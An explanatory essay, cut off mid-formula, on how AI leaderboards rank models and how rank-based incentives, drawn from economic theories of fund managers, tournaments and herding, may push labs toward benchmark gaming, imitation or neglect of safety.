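# Relative ranking, benchmark hugging and safety in frontier AI development

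## How AI models are ranked and what benchmark hugging would look like

AI labs, the companies and research groups that train large AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Moonshot. Outsiders judge them largely by leaderboards, which are public tables that order models by test scores or users' votes. A model's place on a leaderboard is a relative ranking, which shows how it did against its rivals. An absolute standard is a fixed requirement that a model meets or misses, whatever its rivals do. The question is whether relative ranking changes how labs behave, particularly by drawing effort away from safety.

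Fund managers have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. They invest other people's money, and clients compare their results with an index such as the S&P 500, a list of shares whose combined return represents the market. Suppose the index gains 8% in a year. A manager who copied it and charged a 1% fee returns 7% and is unlikely to be fired for it. A manager who relied on their own judgement might return 15% or lose 5%, and losing 5% in a year when everyone else made money can get a manager fired. This danger, which economists call career risk, gives managers a reason to stay near the index even when they have better ideas. Some practise closet indexing, which means they sell a fund as actively managed and charge for active management but follow the index closely.

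The comparison is useful mainly because funds leave records. Researchers can calculate what fraction of a fund's holdings differs from the index (its "active share"), but nobody can do quite the same for an AI lab. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a manager who wants to be average can buy the index, while a lab has to build a model, and even staying in the middle of a leaderboard takes a great deal of work.

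### Votes: Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking.

To turn the votes into a table, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each AI model has an unknown strength *R*. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, give the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B as

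$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. The site first used the Elo system from competitive chess, which adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a released AI model mostly stays the same. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, which then ran the site, gave this stability as a reason for fitting all the votes at once. The new method produced steadier ratings and more accurate margins of error.

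Arena still prints its ratings on a chess-like scale, a change of units that Arena calls "purely cosmetic". On the usual Elo scale, if *d* is the gap between two ratings, the higher-rated model wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a gap of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the first-place model beat the twentieth-place model 58% of the time, which means voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model in 42 comparisons out of 100. The rating gap between the two is *d* = 400 × log₁₀(0.58/0.42), or about 56 points.

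The field was about as tight in late November 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in its text table for 23–29 November with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. That 39-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for Gemini 4 Carbon against Kimi K3. The previous week's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives margins of error of ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±5 for Gemini 4 Argon, which was second, 7 points behind. The table ranks one of Google's two models above the other even though the votes do not settle which is better.

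First place also changes hands quickly. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 27 September 2026 with 1509 points and lost it four days later to Gemini 4 Argon, which had 1525. By the formula above, that 16-point lead means voters preferred Gemini 4 Argon in about 52 of 100 comparisons.

Votes also reflect taste in style. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) added "style control", which estimates how much long answers, headers, bold text and lists contribute to a model's rating and adjusts for them. For its newer table of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), Arena assigns models to users' sessions at random instead of using paired votes. It then compares outcomes, such as whether the user marks the task as a success and how fast the model recovers from its own errors.

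### Averages: Artificial Analysis

A composite score averages several tests into one number. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent one, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four groups (office work, coding, science and general knowledge). Each group carries a quarter of the weight, divided unevenly among its tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to real software projects, counts for 15% of the total, and a test on long PDF documents counts for 5%. Ten extra points on FrontierCode therefore raise the composite by 1.5 points, while ten on the PDF test raise it by 0.5, so a lab that cared only about the composite would have more reason to assign engineers to FrontierCode.

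Whoever chooses the tests and weights has some influence over the result. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced much of its test suite. Under the new version, the best open-weights model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published or promised to publish) was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 under the previous version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The redesign also put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, which labs cannot easily train on. An interim update the month before had already added private tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm had also dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science benchmark, because the best models had little left to gain on it.

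Claude Opus 5.5 led the new composite at its launch with 58 points, though it came first on only three of the nine tests. Five other models led the remaining six. Gemini 4 Argon, then top of Arena's text table, came sixth with 50 points. A model's score also depends on its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest setting, at about a tenth of the cost.

### Fixed tests: ARC-AGI

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI benchmarks are single tests with a human reference point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the current version as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public took part in testing, and the organisers recorded the median number of actions people needed to finish each level. A model's result can therefore be compared with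 human performance even if no other model has taken the test.

The organisers try to stop models from scoring well from memory. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a public training set and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. One hidden set could have leaked because it passed through companies' servers during testing, while the other has stayed private. The organisers report top scores only on the hidden sets.

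Even with hidden tasks, the score depends a lot on how the tester connects the model to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which fits the second setup. The near-perfect scores of newer models in the same table therefore probably come from adapted setups too. The leading models now score so close to the maximum that the benchmark is of little use for ranking them.

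### Who leads at the end of November 2026

In late November 2026, three labs could each claim first place on a different ranking. Google led Arena's text table. Anthropic's model ranked first among 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI had the top score on ARC-AGI-3, and its GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

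| Leaderboard | First | Second | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1520 | 23–29 November | IT之家 |
| Arena, web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1824 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1819 | 16–22 November | IT之家 |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | Artificial Analysis |
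| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI), 100% | GPT-6 (OpenAI), 99.95% | 20 November | ARC Prize |

### Two things "hugging" could mean

In finance, benchmark hugging means staying close to the index to avoid looking bad. For an AI lab, the phrase could describe two different habits.

One is score-chasing, also called benchmaxxing, which means putting effort into a test score beyond what improves the model in general. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to describing it in a 2025 podcast interview that Willison (2025) quotes, when he said of Arena that the version Meta released "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down". The remark implies that developers can tune a model for Arena and that doing so raises its rank.

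The other is imitation, where a lab picks the same research directions, methods or product features as its rivals. This is closer to what the cautious fund manager does, because if every lab bets on the same approach and it disappoints, no single research director looks foolish. A lab that chases scores is trying to raise its rank, not merely to avoid standing out. A lab can do one without the other, for example by tuning an unusual model heavily for Arena or by copying a rival's coding product that no leaderboard measures.

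Two models can reach the same average with very different strengths, so similar scores alone are not evidence of imitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models shrank during 2025. This narrowing of the distance between the leader and its followers is called crowding. Some crowding also comes from tests that are too easy, because all the models score near the top. The 12-point gap that opened on Artificial Analysis' harder suite suggests that easy tests caused some of the earlier closeness.

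### Three claims to test separately

The worry about rank combines three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets used as if it supported the others.

The best evidence that labs chase scores would be a model that does much better on a public test than on a fresh, private test of the same skill and difficulty. Other evidence would include versions that a lab builds for a leaderboard and never releases, and internal targets or bonuses tied to rank. Gains on public tests that carry over to private tests and ordinary work would be evidence against the claim. A rising score alone doesn't show whether a lab is chasing scores, because heavy practice on a coding test isn't score-chasing if the model gets better at coding.

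**Labs and models grow alike.** Evidence for this claim would have to show change over time, with capability profiles (a model's relative strengths in coding, mathematics, writing and so on) drawing closer together or models increasingly making the same mistakes. If two models each get 90% of questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. A much larger overlap means that the models resemble each other or that some questions are hard for everyone. Lasting specialisation would count against the claim. Artificial Analysis' nine tests have six different leaders, but this is only weak evidence of specialisation, because small differences between otherwise similar models would produce the same pattern. Even clear convergence would not show that leaderboards caused it. Labs read the same papers, hire from each other and sell to the same customers,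 which would make them alike even if nobody published a leaderboard.

**Safety suffers as a result.** Evidence for this claim would include a lab shortening its safety testing after a rival's launch, or citing competitors as the reason for weakening its safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards). The case would be stronger if labs under more pressure did this more often. Evidence against the claim includes labs holding back a model on safety grounds and accepting a lower rank, or safety work keeping pace as competition grows. This claim is the hardest to test because it depends on what a lab would have done without the race. It also doesn't follow from the other two, since the hours spent on raising a score might be taken from product design rather than safety work. A leaderboard can even reward a little caution. One of the nine tests in the Intelligence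 Index gives zero for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail, though that test carries only 5% of the weight.

### Why a rank cannot show that a lab is safe enough

Someone who sees only a safety ranking cannot tell whether any lab is safe enough, or whether the labs are becoming safer. For example, two imaginary labs, A and B, might be required to have models that refuse at least 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. If A's model refuses 90% and B's refuses 80%, A ranks first, but neither lab meets the requirement. If A improves to 99.8% and B to 99.5%, A still ranks first, and both meet it. If A instead cuts its safety team and falls from 90% to 85% while B stays at 80%, A ranks first again, even though it has become more dangerous.

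Arena's ratings have the same limitation. If all the models became worse by the same amount, the leaderboard would not change. This is because adding the same constant *c* to every model's strength multiplies each term in the Bradley–Terry fraction by *e^c*, which cancels and leaves every win probability unchanged.

A fixed requirement avoids this problem, but once both labs pass, a buyer can no longer use it to tell which is safer. Someone also has to choose the 99% threshold and write the test, and a lab can optimize for that number as easily as for a rank.

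## What economic theory predicts when people are judged by rank

Economic theory predicts that people judged against others will sometimes copy them and sometimes gamble, depending largely on how rewards are arranged. It makes sense to copy when the main danger is finishing near the bottom, and to gamble when only a place at the top is rewarded.

### Dismissal or a prize

Suppose two fund managers of average skill can each expect to match the index over time. The cautious manager's tracking error, the standard deviation of the fund's return minus the index return, is 1 percentage point, and the bold manager's is 6. Each manager's results relative to the index follow a bell curve centred on zero.

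Their employer fires anyone who trails the index by more than 3 points in a year. That would be a shortfall of three standard deviations for the cautious manager, which is very rare, but only half a standard deviation for the bold one. If the employer instead fires nobody and pays a prize for beating the index by 10 points, the odds are as follows.

| Outcome in one year | Tracking error of 1 point | Tracking error of 6 points |
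|---|---|---|
| Trails the index by more than 3 points (dismissal) | 0.1% | 31% |
| Beats the index by more than 10 points (prize) | almost 0% | 5% |

Both managers should stay close to the index under the dismissal rule and move away from it under the prize rule. If the employer uses both rules, a manager who doesn't mind risk should choose the bold strategy only if the prize is worth more than about 6.4 times the loss from being dismissed.

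Even if the bold manager is skilled enough to beat the index by an average of 2 points a year, the chance of dismissal is still 20%, roughly 150 times the cautious manager's.

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) gives a general rule for contests in which a fixed share of contestants win. If fewer than half win, contestants improve their odds by taking more risk and doing something different from the others. If more than half win, they do better by taking less risk and acting like the others. These choices are best whatever the other contestants do, provided that results follow bell curves and contestants can change their risk.

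Copying works as a safe strategy because it shrinks the gaps between contestants. If two results each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If each lab's results have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical gap between two labs is about 14 points when their results are unrelated and about 4.5 points when the correlation is 0.9. A lab that can raise money as long as it stays in the top ten therefore has a reason to follow its rivals' methods, while a lab that gains only from being first has a reason to try different ones.

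### Reputation and copying

Rank can matter even when nobody's contract mentions it. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied people whose future pay depends on how able employers think they are. In the model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and at the start neither they nor the manager know the manager's ability. When output comes in one point higher than expected, employers raise their estimate of ability by

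$$k = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ability}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{ability}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}$$

If the variance of luck is three times that of ability, *k* is a quarter. The manager therefore has a reason to work hard even on a fixed salary. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so a manager who slacked off would look less able. The incentive is strongest early in a career, because employers have little left to learn about a manager with a long record. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics, clarifies the assumptions and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

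According to Holmström, this pressure can help or harm the employer, depending on how closely what builds a manager's reputation matches what makes the firm money. In an AI lab, a researcher who worked on a top-ranked model can point to it when applying for the next job, while one who prevented an accident may have much less to show.

Reputation can also make people avoid risk. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) models a manager who gets a small raise after surprisingly good work and a large pay cut after surprisingly bad work. Under these terms, even managers who are otherwise indifferent to risk avoid it. This result holds only if the current employer can see the manager's performance and other employers cannot. Public leaderboards weaken that condition for a lab as a whole, though outsiders still can't see much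 of what each employee contributed.

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why a manager might ignore good information and copy someone else. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Some managers are able and others aren't, but nobody knows which, not even the managers themselves. Able managers receive useful private information, while the rest receive noise that looks just like it. The key assumption is that able managers' errors are correlated, for instance because the same unforeseeable event misleads all of them, while less able managers' errors are unrelated.

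Some invented numbers show how this works. Half of all managers are able, and the project is as likely to succeed as to fail. An able manager's information is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always receive the same information. Everyone else's is right half the time. Ana goes first, gets bad news and declines to invest. Ben has good news. If outsiders assume that both managers act on their own information, they will put the chance that Ben is able at:

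| Ben's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ana's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from Ana's | 53% | 13% |

A manager's reputation suffers far more from being wrong alone than from being wrong along with someone else. If two managers disagree, at least one of them isn't able, because able managers would have had the same news. Ana's bad news and Ben's good news cancel out, so Ben thinks success and failure are equally likely. Averaged over those two outcomes, Ben's reputation is 56% if he agrees with Ana and 33% if he disagrees. He therefore copies Ana and ignores his good news. Outsiders can work this out, so they learn nothing about Ben from his decision, and his investors lose the benefit of what he knew.

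*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) shows that herding usually doesn't need these correlated errors, though Scharfstein and Stein believed it did. If the managers' errors are unrelated in the example above, Ben's expected reputation is 45% whether he invests or declines, but only because the project's odds were exactly even. Suppose instead that everyone starts out thinking the project has a 60% chance of success, and that Ana gets good news and invests while Ben gets bad news. Their news cancels out again, so Ben still thinks the chance is 60%. Investing now gives him an expected reputation of 48%, against 42% for declining, so he copies her. If success earns $1 million and failure loses $2 million, his investors lose $200,000 on average. The paper also shows that in a long enough line of managers, such herding is certain to start eventually.

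Investors may herd even if they care only about profit and not about their reputations, because earlier decisions contain information. After enough people have made the same choice, those decisions outweigh one person's private doubts. In some simple cases, copying for information and copying to protect a reputation produce exactly the same decisions. If several labs adopt a method soon after a rival succeeds with it, they may be protecting their reputations, or they may just have learned that the method works.

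The prediction changes if managers know how able they are. Suppose most use a standard method and a new one offers better odds. Managers who use the standard method share much of the same luck, so an employer can compare them fairly accurately. Anyone who uses the new method is harder to judge. If the employer fires people whose apparent ability falls below some cut-off, a manager a little above it wants an accurate comparison, because bad luck with the new method could look like incompetence. A much better manager is unlikely to be fired even after bad luck, and so takes the better odds. A manager below the cut-off may also prefer the new method, since an accurate comparison would mean dismissal. Managers in the middle therefore keep to the standard method, while the strongest and weakest try the new one. If labs behave this way, those in the middle of the leaderboards should imitate the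 most.

### Contests for a prize

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked when it makes sense to pay workers by rank. Two equally able workers compete. Each chooses how much to invest in skill, which sets their average output, and luck does the rest. The winner gets *W*₁ and the loser *W*₂, however close the result. Each worker keeps investing until

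$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The left side is the cost of raising average output by one more unit. The right side is the gap between the prizes multiplied by *g*(0), which is how much that unit improves the chance of winning. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then *g*(0) = 1/(2σ√π). With σ at 10 units and a prize gap of $100,000, one more unit of output adds about 2.8 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth about $2,800. If σ doubles, the extra unit is worth half as much, and the firm has to double the prize gap to get the same effort.

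Workers who don't mind risk invest as much effort in a well-designed contest as they would if the firm paid them for each unit of output. Lazear and Rosen add that a fixed standard, with a higher payment for anyone who beats it, can give them the same incentive. On this theory, a lab could get as much effort from its staff by setting a fixed requirement as by telling them to beat a rival.

Judging workers by rank is useful mostly because it can make performance easier to measure. It is often easier to see who did better than how well each person did. Rank also removes the effect of luck that affects everyone, such as an unexpectedly hard test. But it makes a worker's result depend on the opponent's luck too. If each worker's individual luck has variance σ² and shared luck has variance *s*², the noise in a comparison is 2σ², while the noise in a worker's own output is σ² + *s*². Comparing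 workers is therefore less noisy only when shared luck varies more than individual luck.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers cannot choose how much risk to take. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) lets contestants choose both their effort and their risk. A contestant who could produce a result of 50 for certain can instead take an even chance of 0 or 100, or any other gamble with the same average. The main result is that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort on average, for a wide range of assumptions about how burdensome effort is. In comparable models without the gambles, a single prize produces the least effort when each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before. The gambles change this because a contestant can sometimes get a very high result without the effort needed to guarantee it.

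A single large prize also makes results more variable. Kim and colleagues point out that an organiser who dislikes this may prefer to split the prize among several contestants. Their example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a British contest to find the best locomotive. One entry, *Cycloped*, was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. *Novelty* had a new design that might have been extremely powerful or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won. A railway company needs only one good engine and can ignore the failures. With AI, a failed gamble could hurt people outside the contest, so high average effort is a poor measure of whether the contest is worth having.

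### Pay tied to an index

Fund managers' pay often depends on how they do against an index, an arrangement that economists call benchmarking. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2023), in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?*, explain why investors choose it and why they may choose too much of it. In their model a manager can earn extra returns, for example by lending out shares, but bears the cost of that work personally. Investors can't observe the portfolio, so they pay

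$$w = a\,r_{\text{fund}} - b\,r_{\text{index}} + c$$

In this formula, *a* is the manager's share of the fund's return, *b* is the deduction for the index's return and *c* is a fixed salary. The deduction protects the manager from swings in the market. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, a manager who holds half a share of the index for the fund has no market risk. When the index share rises by $10, the fund gains $5, which adds $3 to the manager's pay, and the deduction takes $3 away. This protection makes the manager willing to hold more shares and do more of the costly work.

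Each investor gains from writing such a contract. But when all of them do it, their managers buy the same shares, which raises the price and lowers the expected return. Each manager still bears the full cost of the work for a smaller reward, so everyone's contracts become less effective. Individual investors ignore this effect because no single contract moves the price. A planner who took it into account would choose a smaller *a* and *b*.

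The waste is clearest when every investor uses a fund, because the funds together must then hold all the shares in existence. Stronger incentives therefore cannot increase the total they hold or the extra return they earn. The planner would drop the index from the contracts and split the risk equally between investor and manager, but investors acting separately still pay for incentives that only push up the share price.

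Kashyap and colleagues' result depends on managers' hidden costs, on contracts that cannot adjust to every possible market outcome, and on what managers do to earn their returns. They note that Sockin and Xiaolan found that a planner would want more benchmarking in a model where managers gather costly information. They also cite work by Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes in which paying managers relative to their peers leads them to take correlated actions.

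The argument about crowding doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a leaderboard has no share price for labs to push up. Something similar could happen where labs compete for the same scarce chips or researchers. Each lab would have a reason to bid more for them, but if the supply were fixed, the labs together would get no more than before.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In the models so far, people put effort into one thing, and their reward depends on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher may spend more time on basic skills and less on the other two.

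Suppose that task 1 is measurable and task 2 isn't. The best bonus rate for task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The denominator lowers the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). The most important term is *C*₁₂, which measures how much harder work on one task makes doing more of the other. The tasks compete for effort if it is positive, and are complements, each making the other easier, if it is negative.

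In a simple example, *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal 1 and measurement is perfect. If the tasks have no effect on each other, the best bonus rate is 1. If they compete, with *C*₁₂ at 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5, because each unit added to the bonus rate raises effort on the measured task by 1.33 units and lowers effort on the unmeasured one by 0.67. If they are complements, with *C*₁₂ at −0.5, a higher bonus raises effort on both tasks, and the best rate is 1.5.

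This calculation assumes that the worker would put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus, as many teachers would. Holmström and Milgrom also describe an extreme case in which the tasks compete fully for the worker's attention and the job is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. The employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

The effect of leaderboards on safety depends partly on the kind of safety work involved. Tests that delay a launch probably take time away from competing for first place. Training a model to follow instructions reliably might improve both its safety and its rank, in which case pressure to rank highly could improve some aspects of safety. A lab may well do both kinds of work, so the overall effect could go either way.

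Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an employer cannot measure a task, the only way to encourage it through pay is to weaken the rewards for the tasks that compete with it. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could do this by setting up a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on any leaderboard. That would keep the team's attention on safety, but the lab's executives would still have to divide money and computing power between the safety team and the people trying to reach first place.

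## Formal models of AI labs that compete for rank

Economists developed most theories of rank with employees and investors in mind. In 2026 several groups of researchers built models in which the competitors are AI labs. Depending on the model, a lab can get ahead by training for a particular test, choosing which abilities to develop, or speeding up its research. In each model, the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own choices.

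### Training for the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe a game between the designer of a leaderboard and several developers. The designer chooses the benchmark and the testing procedure. Each developer already has a model with some underlying ability and decides how much extra training to give it on material that resembles the benchmark. This training raises the score but not the underlying ability. Developers know how able every model is, while the designer sees only the scores. Developer *i* receives

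$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

where *R* is the reward for a given rank, *e* is the amount of extra training and *c* is its cost. As in Lazear and Rosen's contests, only the order matters.

Such a contest may never settle, as an invented example shows. Without extra training, lab A's model would score 80 and lab B's 78. Each additional point costs $1 million, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and ties go to A. B can profit by spending slightly more than $2 million to take first place. A then has a reason to spend a little to get back in front, and B to spend more. This continues until A scores 88. B would now have to pay more than $10 million to win $10 million, so it does better to spend nothing. But then A would win without its $8 million of extra training, so it does better to spend nothing too, which lets B overtake it for slightly more than $2 million again.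 Whatever the two budgets are, at least one lab would want to change its own.

Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody does any extra training. The lab in last place has no reason to pay for training that leaves it last. The lab above it then has nothing to defend against, and the same reasoning continues up the table. Doing no extra training is an equilibrium only if, for every lab below first place,

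$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r$$

The left side is the cost to the lab at rank *r* of passing the lab just above it, and the right side is the gain from doing so. If the gain is larger than the cost for even one pair of neighbouring labs, there is no equilibrium.

Labs are therefore most tempted to overtake a rival where scores are close and moving up one place greatly increases the reward. (Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that large differences in reward cause the instability, although they sometimes write that small ones do.) The temptation is greatest near first place if only the winner gains anything, and around tenth place if investors fund any lab in the top ten. If the reward declines gradually down the table, moving up one place gains a lab little, so it has less reason to train for the test. Scores tend to be close on benchmarks that most models have nearly solved, and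 on new, very hard ones where every model does badly.

The theorem applies only to labs that each choose one definite amount of training. In the example above, the labs could reach an equilibrium by choosing their budgets at random, so that neither could predict the other's. B would then finish first 48% of the time even though A has the better model, so buyers would learn almost nothing from the ranking. On average, the two labs would spend a total of $8 million competing for a $10 million reward.

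### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed in 2025. The benchmark's designer gives every model the same amount of training on the benchmark's material before scoring it. This works because such training has diminishing returns. A lab that did no special preparation catches up with those that did, and any further training raises the score only slightly. With enough tuning, no lab gains enough from overtaking the one ranked just above it to justify extra training, so the ranking follows underlying ability.

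To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with size standing in for ability. They trained each one for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. They then fitted a curve to each model's scores. According to these curves, 18 extra steps would be enough to change the ranking if the designer did no tuning, but changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps if the designer first tuned every model for 3,000 steps.

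The larger figure is much less certain than the finding that overtaking gets harder, because it comes from extending the curves to roughly 130 times the amount of training that the researchers observed. A little tuning might be enough anyway. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one place were worth 1,000 steps of training, about four steps of tuning would remove the incentive for the pair of models that is hardest to stabilise.

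The result depends on stronger models keeping their advantage as the target score rises. It could fail if a weaker model learned faster from the extra training. The five Qwen models come from one family and had similar earlier training, which makes them easier to compare than models from rival labs. The theory also assumes that scores are noise-free and that each developer makes a single decision. It leaves out other ways to climb the ranking, such as submitting several near-identical versions of a model, which Hays and colleagues study.

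Tune-before-test has practical drawbacks too. The designer needs enough computing power to train every model, and companies that keep their models on their own servers would have to allow the training. The procedure also partly measures how well a model learns from the tuning, which may not be what a buyer wants to know.

### Choosing which abilities to build

Extra training in Chen and colleagues' game is wasteful because it improves nothing except the score. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, make the opposite assumption, that every investment makes a model more capable, and ask whether labs will end up with similar models. Each of *N* labs divides its investment among categories such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is

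$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{j,k}) - c(x_i)$$

Here *θ* is a lab's ability in category *k*, and *σ* converts the difference between two labs' abilities into the chance of winning a comparison, as Arena's formula does. The weight *w* is the category's importance, and *c* is the cost of the lab's total investment *x*. The first part of the formula is therefore the lab's average win rate against its rivals.

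Labs differ in their production functions, which describe how much ability they get from each investment. A lab with excellent programmers and a large collection of code might need less investment to improve its model's coding. If two labs have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. They face the same weights and the same rivals, so the best investment for one is also the best for the other. If their production functions are nearly the same, their models will be too, as long as small differences in technology don't cause large changes in investment.

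No lab copies another in this model, so similar capability profiles are not enough to show imitation.

Comparative advantage can keep labs different. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two labs compete in two equally important categories, such as coding and mathematics. Lab A is stronger in coding and lab B in mathematics. An investment of *x* produces an ability of log(1 + *x*) in a lab's stronger category and a quarter of that in its weaker one. Each unit of investment costs 1/18 on a scale where winning every comparison is worth 1.

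In equilibrium each lab invests one unit in its stronger category and nothing in the other. A wins two thirds of the coding comparisons and one third of the mathematics comparisons. If A started to invest in mathematics, it would gain only 1/36 per unit, half the cost. If both labs were equally good at both categories, they would each invest 1.25 units in each category, and their models would be the same.

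In either case, each lab wins half of its comparisons overall, just as it would if neither had invested. Users still get better models from the spending.

Another example shows that labs with very different methods can build models with almost the same profile, because the test gives one category 65% of the weight. The first lab can improve in that category mainly through one kind of investment, and the second lab through another. Each puts all its money into the kind that works best for it. The first lab's model ends up with abilities of 0.022 and 0.326, and the second's with 0.021 and 0.292.

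Raman and colleagues also study whether the distance between leaders and followers shrinks. In this version of the model, labs invest repeatedly and think only about the current period. If returns diminish and labs that are behind can still improve easily, every lab eventually catches up with the leader in every category. The labs would then be equally good overall and have the same capability profile, so lasting specialisation is possible only if some of these conditions fail. In data from Arena, the researchers find crowding at the top and some persistent differences, which could mean that the labs are still converging or that some never will.

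A lab that cares about its win rate gains a little by raising it from 51% to 52%, even if it passes nobody, whereas a lab that cares only about rank gains nothing until it overtakes someone. Raman and colleagues show that if even a slight advantage wins nearly every comparison, there may be no equilibrium and labs may keep overtaking each other, much as they do in Chen and colleagues' game. A slight advantage is far less decisive in Arena's votes, but if customers and journalists pay attention mainly to first place, labs may care more about rank than about win rates.

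If safety were one of the categories, a larger weight on it would give labs more reason to invest in it. But Raman and colleagues assume that investment always produces the ability the test is meant to measure. With a poor safety test, a lab might improve its score without making its model safer.

### Racing to arrive first

The leaderboard models leave out the possibility that a lab's work could harm others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) included it more than a decade earlier. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by neglecting safety. The paper finds that more teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that the danger increases when teams know more about one another.

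*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example of such a race, in which three labs compete for a commercial prize that usually goes to a lab that develops advanced AI early. The prize does not depend on leaderboard rank. The race spans what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

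At the start, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable, and it keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling AI when it reaches each level of capability. Slowing down also means spending longer at each dangerous level, but with Gan's numbers the extra knowledge matters more. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. Lab *n*'s payoff is

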